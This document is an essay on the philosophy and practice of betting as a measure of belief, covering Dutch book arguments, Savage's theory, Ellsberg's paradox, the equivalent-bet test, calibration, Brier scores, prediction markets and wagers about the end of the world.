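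De Finetti also went further than Ramsey by holding that degrees of belief are the only kind of probability. Ramsey had left room for a different meaning of the word in physics, but de Finetti later adopted the slogan "probability does not exist", meaning that it does not exist outside people's minds. He therefore had to explain why a coin seems to have a probability of its own. He noted that people usually treat a series of tosses as *exchangeable*, which means that they consider sequences equally likely if they differ only in the order of heads and tails. He proved that, for a series that could go on indefinitely, anyone with such credences will bet and learn exactly as if the coin had a fixed but unknown chance of landing heads. Since these credences explain why the coin seems to have a chance, de Finetti saw no need to suppose that it really has one.

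Gillies infers that de Finetti read Ramsey only after 1937, and probably after 1938, since de Finetti's 1938 article on Cambridge probability theorists discussed Keynes and Harold Jeffreys but not Ramsey. In a footnote he added to his 1937 paper in 1964, de Finetti conceded that his formulation "could better, like Ramsey's, deal with expected utilities". Late in life he gave up the betting approach and said that betting belonged to the theory of games.

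### What a sure loss shows

The most obvious objection is that people can refuse to bet. Someone with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 loses money only if a bettor offers them the bets and they accept. The bettor could also buy both tickets from them for $1.20, leaving them 20 cents better off whatever the weather. Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book", and points out that if possible sure losses were a reason to be coherent, possible sure gains would seem to be a reason not to be. He responds by assuming that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A coherent person would then accept the pair of sales too, so incoherence has no special advantage.

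Another objection is that two bets may each be acceptable when the pair is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. They might take either of two $2 bets but refuse both together, because they could lose their bus fare and have to walk home. Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who has already bet a large sum that they will buy no more bets that day, and who may therefore refuse any further bet, however good its odds. Measuring the payoffs in utility does not solve the problem by itself, because two things may be worth more or less together than separately. Ramsey's argument from preference is stronger here because, in the example of the gamble described in two ways, the person faces only one gamble and there are no separate bets whose values must be added.

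It is also unclear why losing money should show that anything is wrong with a belief. Suppose someone has no idea whether the trillionth decimal digit of pi is even, and has a credence of 0.5 that it is. The answer is mathematically necessary, so one side of a bet at that price is bound to lose. But 0.5 seems more reasonable than being certain either way without doing the calculation.

Many philosophers reply that a Dutch book only exposes a fault that exists whether or not anyone bets. The two tickets on the weather always pay exactly $1 in total. The person with credences of 0.6 in each outcome values that dollar at $1 when someone hands it to them, but at $1.20 when it comes as two tickets. Brad Armendt calls this "divided-mind" inconsistency, and Brian Skyrms reads Ramsey's remark about the cunning bettor as describing the same fault.

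This reply deals with refusals to bet and with Czech books, because the conflict lies in how the person values the options, not in what happens to their money. It still assumes that the pair of tickets is worth the sum of what each ticket is worth, which is reasonable for small stakes but not in the bus fare example. It also doesn't cover the digit of pi example, since someone unsure of a mathematical truth need not be valuing anything in two ways. Ramsey seems to have accepted such cases. He wrote that it may be right to have an intermediate degree of belief in a mathematical proposition nobody has yet decided, even though formal logic allows only complete belief in a formal truth.

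The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the fault lies in the credences together with how the person uses them to value options. This is enough under Ramsey's definition of degree of belief, but not for anyone who thinks a person could have credences without using them this way.

### Savage's reversal

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage gave a full proof of the kind Ramsey had only sketched. He took from de Finetti the view of probability as personal opinion and, like him, began with judgements that one event is more likely than another. He took less from Ramsey, whom he read only after working out his own theory. The book made personal probability respectable among statisticians. De Finetti said in 1976 that, thanks to Savage, people no longer regarded his work as "a blasphemous but harmless heresy" (quoted in Cifarelli and Regazzini, *De Finetti's Contribution to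 Probability and Statistics*, 1996).

Ramsey measured utilities first and then credences. Savage did the reverse. On his definition, someone thinks rain more likely than a strike if they would rather have a prize depend on rain than on a strike, however much they want the prize. To get a number, an observer can compare rain with coin tosses. Three tosses have eight possible results, which we can suppose the person finds equally likely. If they would rather have the prize depend on rain than on any six of these results, but would rather have it depend on any seven than on rain, their credence in rain lies between 6/8 and 7/8. More tosses narrow the range. The observer can then use the person's credences to measure their utilities. If the prize has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, an outcome has a utility of 0.75 when the person values it as much as a gamble that they have a credence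 of 0.75 will yield the prize, and that otherwise yields nothing.

Savage's method doesn't need a neutral proposition, but it assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state of the world. When this is false, the measurement goes wrong as it did with the swimming tickets. Suppose someone has a credence of 1/2 that prices will double by the time their bets pay out, which would make each dollar worth half as much to them. They will choose between small dollar bets exactly like someone who has a credence of 1/3 that prices will double and thinks a dollar will be worth the same either way, so Savage's method gives both people a credence of 1/3.

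Describing the outcomes more fully, for example as "a dollar when prices have doubled", creates a difficulty for Savage's theory. The theory requires preferences between acts that attach any outcome to any state, but nobody can receive a dollar at doubled prices if prices have stayed the same. Ramsey's final step avoids this difficulty because he let each outcome include the truth or falsity of the proposition he was measuring.

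### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that seem reasonable to many people but fit no credences at all. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. People choose between these two bets:

- $100 if the ball is red
- $100 if the ball is black

They then choose between two more:

- $100 if the ball is red or yellow
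- $100 if the ball is black or yellow

Many people bet on red in the first pair, and on black or yellow in the second. If they are maximising expected utility, the first choice implies c(red) > c(black). The second implies c(black) + c(yellow) > c(red) + c(yellow), so c(black) > c(red). How much people value money cannot explain these choices, since every bet pays either $100 or nothing. Savage's axioms rule them out because the two bets in each pair give the same result if the ball is yellow, so yellow should make no difference to the choice.

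People who choose this way prefer to know their chances. They know that 30 of the 90 balls are red and the other 60 are black or yellow, but not how many are black. They might pay no more than 20 cents for a $1 ticket on black and refuse to sell one for less than 50 cents. If they have the same two prices for yellow and a single price of 33⅓ cents for red, no Dutch book is possible, because a credence of 1/3 in each colour fits all these prices. De Finetti's argument doesn't apply to them because it assumes one price for both buying and selling. Ramsey said that where an axiom of consistency fails, the corresponding notion of degree of belief becomes invalid. On his account, these people may have no precise degree of belief that the ball is black.

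### Being describable as having credences

Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Rejecting Representationalism* that even when people's choices satisfy every axiom, a representation theorem shows only that they can be described as maximising expected utility with certain credences, not that they really have those credences. If Sherlock Holmes acquired Moriarty's beliefs and desires but kept his own preferences, for example, the theorem would give him the same credences as before, even though his beliefs had changed.

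Suppose, for example, that someone's real credences are 0.25 in heads and 0.25 in tails, but that they always weight outcomes by the square roots of their credences when making choices. The weights are then 0.5 and 0.5, so their choices look consistent even though their credences break the first law.

Meacham and Weisberg present defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. If they mean it as an empirical claim that people's credences are the ones the theorem assigns, the claim conflicts with repeated experimental findings that people do not maximise expected utility. If they instead define credences as the ones the theorem assigns, anyone who has credences in this sense automatically obeys the laws of probability, and it is pointless to say that people should.

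The best reply is to accept the definition, as Ramsey did, and deny that it makes the laws trivial. Ramsey held that a degree of belief has no precise meaning until we say how to measure it. If the person with the square roots differs from an ordinary person only in the number we attach to their confidence, this is like measuring the size of a square field by its side instead of its area. Ramsey's scale is the one on which credences directly weight utilities. If other evidence, such as how surprised the person would be by heads, showed that 0.25 was the right number, Meacham and Weisberg would be right that the theorem doesn't describe that kind of confidence.

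The laws do not hold trivially, because Ramsey's method can measure each credence from a few choices. Someone's choices could give credences of 0.5 in rain, 0.4 in a late bus given rain, and 0.3 in both, which break the third law. Ramsey distinguished two levels of consistency. A person has a definite degree of belief in a proposition only if they are willing to bet on it at the same odds whatever the stake. They obey the laws of probability only if their odds on different propositions are also consistent with one another.

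## Putting odds on one's own beliefs in argument and forecasting

Ramsey thought that people were in a sense betting whenever they acted on an uncertain belief, but he never suggested that they were obliged to offer anyone a bet. Many in the rationalist community, a loose network of writers who try to use probability to reason better, now think that someone who asserts a disputed claim should be ready to put odds on it, and preferably money. Some forecasters and economists hold the same view.

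Robin Hanson, who later became an economist, made an early case for betting on academic claims in *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990). He complained that academics gain more by being popular than by being right, and imagined that colleagues would expect them to "put up or shut up" and back their claims with at least token bets. When Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1915, his contemporaries considered it impossible. Hanson imagined him offering a small bet at 1 to 4, risking £1 to win £4, which implies a credence of at least 20%. Opponents who really thought the theory impossible should have been eager to accept the bet, and if they refused, Wegener's estimate of 20% would have gone unchallenged.

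The movement's slogan comes from the economist Alex Tabarrok's *A bet is a tax on bullshit* (2012). He was defending the election forecaster Nate Silver, whom the public editor of the New York Times had criticised for offering to bet on his forecast. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2013) that bets are a very good way to discover what people really think. He also wrote a "Bettor's Oath", promising not to shame opponents who lose.

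These advocates do not seem to have taken the norm from Ramsey. Hanson's long list of references does not include Ramsey, de Finetti or Savage. His precedent is a challenge from about 1651. Chemical physicians offered to divide several hundred patients by lot with the doctors of the medical schools, count the funerals on each side, and bet 300 florins on the result. A supporter writing on Econlib in 2013 named Hanson, Caplan and the economist Julian Simon as influences. Hanson did use the idea behind the Dutch book, since he expected traders to profit from any market odds that broke the laws of probability.

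### The equivalent-bet test

Someone who accepts the norm needs a number to state. In 2007 the business writer Douglas Hubbard popularised a way of finding one, under the name "equivalent bet test". According to *Improve Your Estimations with the Equivalent Bet Test* (Martin-Vegue, 2019), the test goes back to a "probability wheel" that the decision analysts Carl Spetzler and Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein described in 1975. Julia Galef, a writer on reasoning, recommends the test in her book *The Scout Mindset* (2021).

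*Rational difficulties* quotes a version from the New Yorker in which you can win $10,000 in one of two ways. You can bet that self-driving cars will be on the road within a year, or you can reach blindly into a box and try to pull out the one marked ball. Suppose you prefer the box when it holds four balls and the car bet when it holds twenty-four. Your credence in the claim about cars is then between 1/24 and 1/4. You also prefer the box at ten balls and the car bet at sixteen, which narrows the range. At twelve you cannot choose, so your credence is about 1/12, or 8%.

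Let *c* be your credence in the claim, *k* the known chance of drawing the marked ball, *u* the utility of having the prize and *z* the utility of not having it. At the point of indifference,

*cu* + (1 − *c*)*z* = *ku* + (1 − *k*)*z*,

which rearranges to (*c* − *k*)(*u* − *z*) = 0. Since you want the prize, *c* must equal *k*.

As in Ramsey's method, indifference between gambles reveals the credence. The test also avoids most of the faults he found in money bets. Both options lead to the same two outcomes, so it doesn't matter how quickly extra money loses its value to you, and the prize can be large enough to be worth thinking about. You are gambling either way, so a taste or distaste for gambling should affect both options alike. There is also no opponent whose eagerness might make you change your mind. But the test assumes known chances, whereas Ramsey needed only a neutral proposition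 with a credence of 1/2. In this respect it is closer to Savage's comparisons with coin tosses.

The test is still inaccurate if the claim affects how much the prize is worth to you. As with the swimming tickets, your apparent odds are your true odds times the prize's value if the claim is true, divided by its value if the claim is false. Suppose you have a credence of 0.2 in a hyperinflation that would make $10,000 worth a tenth as much to you. Your apparent odds will be 1/4 × 1/10 = 1/40, and the test will give a credence of about 2%.

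People who prefer known chances, like those who bet on red in Ellsberg's experiment, will also choose the box too often. They can detect this by repeating the test on the claim's denial. If they are indifferent at 8% for the claim and at 80% for its denial, the two add up to 88%, and the 12% missing from 100% reflects their dislike of unknown chances.

People who use the equivalent bet test disagree about whether it improves beliefs or only describes them. According to *How the equivalent bet test actually works*, the test brings in no new evidence, so it can only help people put a number on a confidence they already have. Luke Muehlhauser's *How to Measure Anything*, a summary of Hubbard's book of the same name, cites research suggesting that even pretending to bet makes people's estimates more accurate. In Hubbard's version, you give a range of years that you are 90% sure includes the year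 Newton published his law of gravitation. You then choose between winning $1,000 if you are right and spinning a dial that gives you a 90% chance of winning the same amount. If you prefer the dial, your range is too narrow. In some studies, people's 90% ranges contained the truth only half the time. Both accounts could be right, because people who notice that "90%" overstates how sure they feel can correct the number without learning anything about Newton.

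### Toadstools and calibration

Someone could use the test carefully, obey every law of probability, and still be badly wrong. A person with a credence of 0.95 that each flight will crash and 0.05 that it won't is coherent, so no one can make a Dutch book against them, but anyone who bets with them about flights will soon win a lot of money. Ramsey said that we want our beliefs to be consistent with the facts as well as with one another, and that it may be better to be "sometimes right than never right".

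Ramsey also judged a belief by the habit that produced it. Suppose someone who sees a yellow toadstool always concludes that it is unwholesome. Ramsey held that the best degree of belief for this habit to produce is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. He said this followed from the meaning of degree of belief, since someone who believes a proposition to degree 0.2 acts in the way that would be best if it were true in a fifth of cases.

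For example, suppose that 20 in every 100 yellow toadstools are unwholesome, and that eating a good one has a value of 10 and eating a bad one a value of −30. Eating all hundred gains 80 × 10 − 20 × 30 = 200. Someone with a credence of 0.2 that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome values eating it at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 and eats it. Someone with a credence of 0.4 values it at −6 and goes without. If eating a bad one had a value of −50, eating all hundred would lose 200. Someone with a credence of 0.2 would then leave them alone, but someone with a credence of 0.1 would eat them and be worse off. Only a credence that matches the true proportion gives the right choice whatever the values of good and bad toadstools.

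It is often unclear which habit to judge. In a note from 1928, Ramsey imagined that he knew the death rate for men of sixty, and that all twenty red-haired men of sixty he had known had lived to seventy. He thought no rule could settle what to expect of another red-haired man of sixty, and that he could only put the evidence before him and "let it act on [his] mind".

Forecasters usually judge the simpler habit of saying "70%" whenever one feels a certain degree of confidence. A person is *calibrated* if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. Galef offers forty trivia questions for practice and says that nobody reaches perfect calibration. Ramsey had applied the same standard to memory. He thought that one's confidence in a feeling of remembering something should depend on how often such feelings are correct.

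A forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. One forecaster says 30% every day. Another says 90% on 25 of the days and 10% on the other 75, and it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second forecaster helps people decide when to carry an umbrella.

The *Brier score* distinguishes them. It is a scoring rule, a formula that grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. For a stated probability *q*, the score is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't, so lower is better. The first forecaster averages 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, and the second averages 0.09. As *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) explains, statisticians can split the average score into three parts, which measure calibration, how well the forecasts separate likely from unlikely cases, and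 how unpredictable the events were overall.

Someone who wants the best expected score should state their real credence. If their credence is *c* and they state *q*, they expect a score of

*c*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *c*)*q*² = (*q* − *c*)² + *c*(1 − *c*).

Only the first term depends on what they say, and it is smallest when *q* = *c*. With a credence of 0.7, they expect a score of 0.21 if they say 70%, 0.25 if they say 90%, and 0.30 if they say they are certain. By the same formula, if *c* is the true proportion of toadstools that are unwholesome, the habit Ramsey recommended has the best average score.

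Tabarrok's proposal for Silver is related to this rule. Mother Jones's *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market* quotes his suggestion that the newspaper bet part of Silver's salary at the odds in Silver's own forecast, choosing the side at random and keeping it secret until after the election. He expected this to make Silver care about accuracy and not about who won. But if the paper is equally likely to buy or sell a $1 ticket at Silver's price, his expected gain is zero whatever price he names. Honesty only makes his winnings and losses less variable, because the average square of the amount he wins or loses is exactly his expected Brier score. The scheme therefore rewards honesty only if he dislikes risk.

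A more accurate forecaster can also lose money where a less accurate one profits, so a good betting record is weak evidence of good calibration. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.6 and a market price of 0.5. One forecaster says 0.45 and another says 0.9. The first has the better expected Brier score, 0.2625 against 0.33, but bets against the event and loses an average of 10 cents on each ticket that pays $1. The second is far too confident but bets on the event and gains an average of 10 cents.

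### Markets against stated probabilities

If people were careless or dishonest about probabilities unless they had money at stake, we would expect betting markets to forecast much better than surveys. Pavel Atanasov, Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested this in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in a market that ranked them by earnings or to state probabilities and receive Brier scores. The participants forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons.

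Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. But stated probabilities from teams (of up to 15 members, according to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac) were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the averages for miscalibration. So the comparison depends heavily on how one combines the answers, and it does not isolate how betting affects honesty.

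In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) had the same people both trade and state probabilities. Combining the stated probabilities with market prices gave significantly more accurate forecasts than the prices alone, so people's statements contained information that their trades had not added to the price.

In the newest large study, markets generally did better than statistical models that use opinion polls, but the study did not compare markets with people's stated credences. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, examined the month before the 2024 American presidential election, using trading data from the betting exchange Kalshi. In the national race, markets without a cap on stakes had average daily Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185, against 0.241 to 0.252 for the three leading models.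 PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219. Kalshi also did better than the models in all seven battleground states. In 24 House races, where people had bet less than $250,000 in total, a model did better, scoring 0.192 against Kalshi's 0.241.

The national result is less impressive than it looks because all the daily scores depend on one outcome. Donald Trump won, so a forecaster who gave him a 59% chance every day would have scored 0.168, and one who gave him 50% would have scored 0.25. The markets did better because their odds favoured the winner, and we can't tell from a single election whether 59% was a better estimate than 50%. The state races add less evidence than the same number of independent races would, since an error in the polls tends to affect many states at once.

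Crane and Strumpf's data on individual traders are more relevant to the norm. People who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and had the worst returns. Those who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the politics of their home areas did not predict which side they took. Under the norm, someone who seldom bets makes a single bet, and in this market such bets seem to have reflected what people wanted as much as what they expected.

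### Betting on the end of the world

Hanson noticed in 1990 that few people would bet that nuclear war will destroy most of civilisation, even if they believed it. The winner could not collect, or would have nothing to buy. The equivalent-bet test fails for the same reason. Its prize would be worthless if the catastrophe happened, so the test gives a credence of 0 for anyone who is not certain that it will happen.

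Caplan found a way round this in a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a rationalist writer who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Because Yudkowsky got the money first, he can benefit from the bet even if he is right.

Let *p* be Yudkowsky's credence that the world will end before he has to pay, and *r* the yearly interest rate after inflation. If he cares only about the money, he breaks even when

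100 = (1 − *p*) × 200/(1 + *r*)¹³, so *p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³/2.

Without interest, the break-even credence is 50%. At 2% annual interest, it is about 35%, because $200 due in thirteen years is worth about $155 today. At 5.5%, it is roughly zero. Caplan wrote in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he saw the wager mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

At a rate of 2%, the bet suggests that Yudkowsky's credence was above 35% and Caplan's below it. Yudkowsky could have made the same bet whether he was 40% or 99% sure. If he would otherwise have had to borrow at 6%, the bet is even weaker evidence of his credence, because it would have been a cheap loan even for someone who thought the world perfectly safe. Yudkowsky also had another motive, serious or not. The terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky hoped to save the world by exploiting Caplan's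 habit of winning bets.

The terms also make it hard to say which belief the bet measures. Caplan wins if any biological humans are living on the Earth's surface, so he would win even if AI had seized power and left a few survivors. If an asteroid killed everyone, he would win under the terms but could not collect, so the break-even figure applies to the end of the world from any cause.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet, with Greg Colbourn, who got $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date. This bet is more revealing because it runs for less than four years. The break-even credence at 2% interest is about 46%, and the bet would be a cheap loan only for someone who otherwise had to pay about 19% a year. But the break-even credence still depends on the interest rate. In the discussion of another bet, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that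 AI will not kill us*, one participant could borrow only at about 10%. At a real rate of 10%, the break-even credence in Caplan's second bet falls to about 27%.

Caplan adds that people who took such pessimism seriously would borrow massively to enjoy their last years, and that he has never met one who claimed to do so. The first claim seems too strong. Someone with a credence of 0.4 in doom has a credence of 0.6 that they will survive and still owe the money, and financial ruin could easily outweigh a few years of luxury.

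### Reasons to refuse

Caplan thinks people contradict themselves if they say a recession next year is 70% likely and then turn down a bet on it. In Econlib's *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically*, he answers the economist Tyler Cowen, who holds that people's investments are their real bets. Caplan points out that someone who expects unemployment to fall may sensibly buy no shares, because share prices may already reflect the expected fall. He thinks that person has no such excuse for refusing a direct bet.

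People may also have other reasons to refuse a bet. Because losing money hurts more when one has little, someone who owns only £100 might refuse to pay £65 for a ticket that pays £100 in a recession, even with a credence of 0.7 that there will be one. Hanson replied that anyone can afford to risk $10 a year. Such small stakes address poverty and caution, but bring back Ramsey's complaint that people can't be bothered with trifles. Hanson hoped that public records of small bets would put people's reputations at stake, which gives them a reason to take care but also a new reason to refuse. Well-known people also face more challengers. Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, noted that Cowen had over twenty times as many Twitter followers as he did, and thought that answering challenges from all of them must be exhausting.

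*Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013) points out that a bet's value also depends on what else a person owns. A builder who would lose work in a recession might pay £75 for the £100 ticket as insurance, though their credence is only 0.7. A debt collector with the same credence, who would get more work in a recession, might refuse to pay even £65.

Ramsey noted that the offer of a bet can change someone's opinion, which gives them another reason to refuse it. Hanson advised people to decline odd bets from strangers. Suppose strangers are three times as likely to offer a bet against a recession when none is coming as when one is. After such an offer, someone who began with odds of 7 to 3 on a recession should have odds of 7 to 9, a credence of about 0.44, and should turn down even money. They may still have been sincere when they said 70%.

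Vague terms also cause trouble, because the judge may decide the bet wrongly. If the chance of that is 15%, someone with a credence of 0.7 in a recession should have a credence of only 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.64 in winning a bet on one. Hanson suggested letting judges declare a question too vague to settle, and much of the Caplan–Yudkowsky bet's text is about what counts as the end of the world.

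Cowen also worried that a duty to bet would be a tax on ideas. On Econlib, Caplan partly conceded this, but said the tax falls on people who think out loud and then won't back down after constructive criticism. Hanson had similarly distinguished offering an idea for discussion from insisting that it is true. Limiting the duty to bet in this way seems sensible, since people need to be able to try out ideas they don't yet believe.

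People refuse bets for many reasons, so a single refusal is weak evidence of what someone believes. An equivalent-bet test removes most of these reasons because it involves no opponent and nothing to lose. Suppose someone says that a recession is 70% likely, but would rather have a 60% chance of winning a prize by drawing from a box of balls than win the same prize if a recession happens. Unless they dislike unknown chances or would value the prize less in a recession, 70% overstates their credence.
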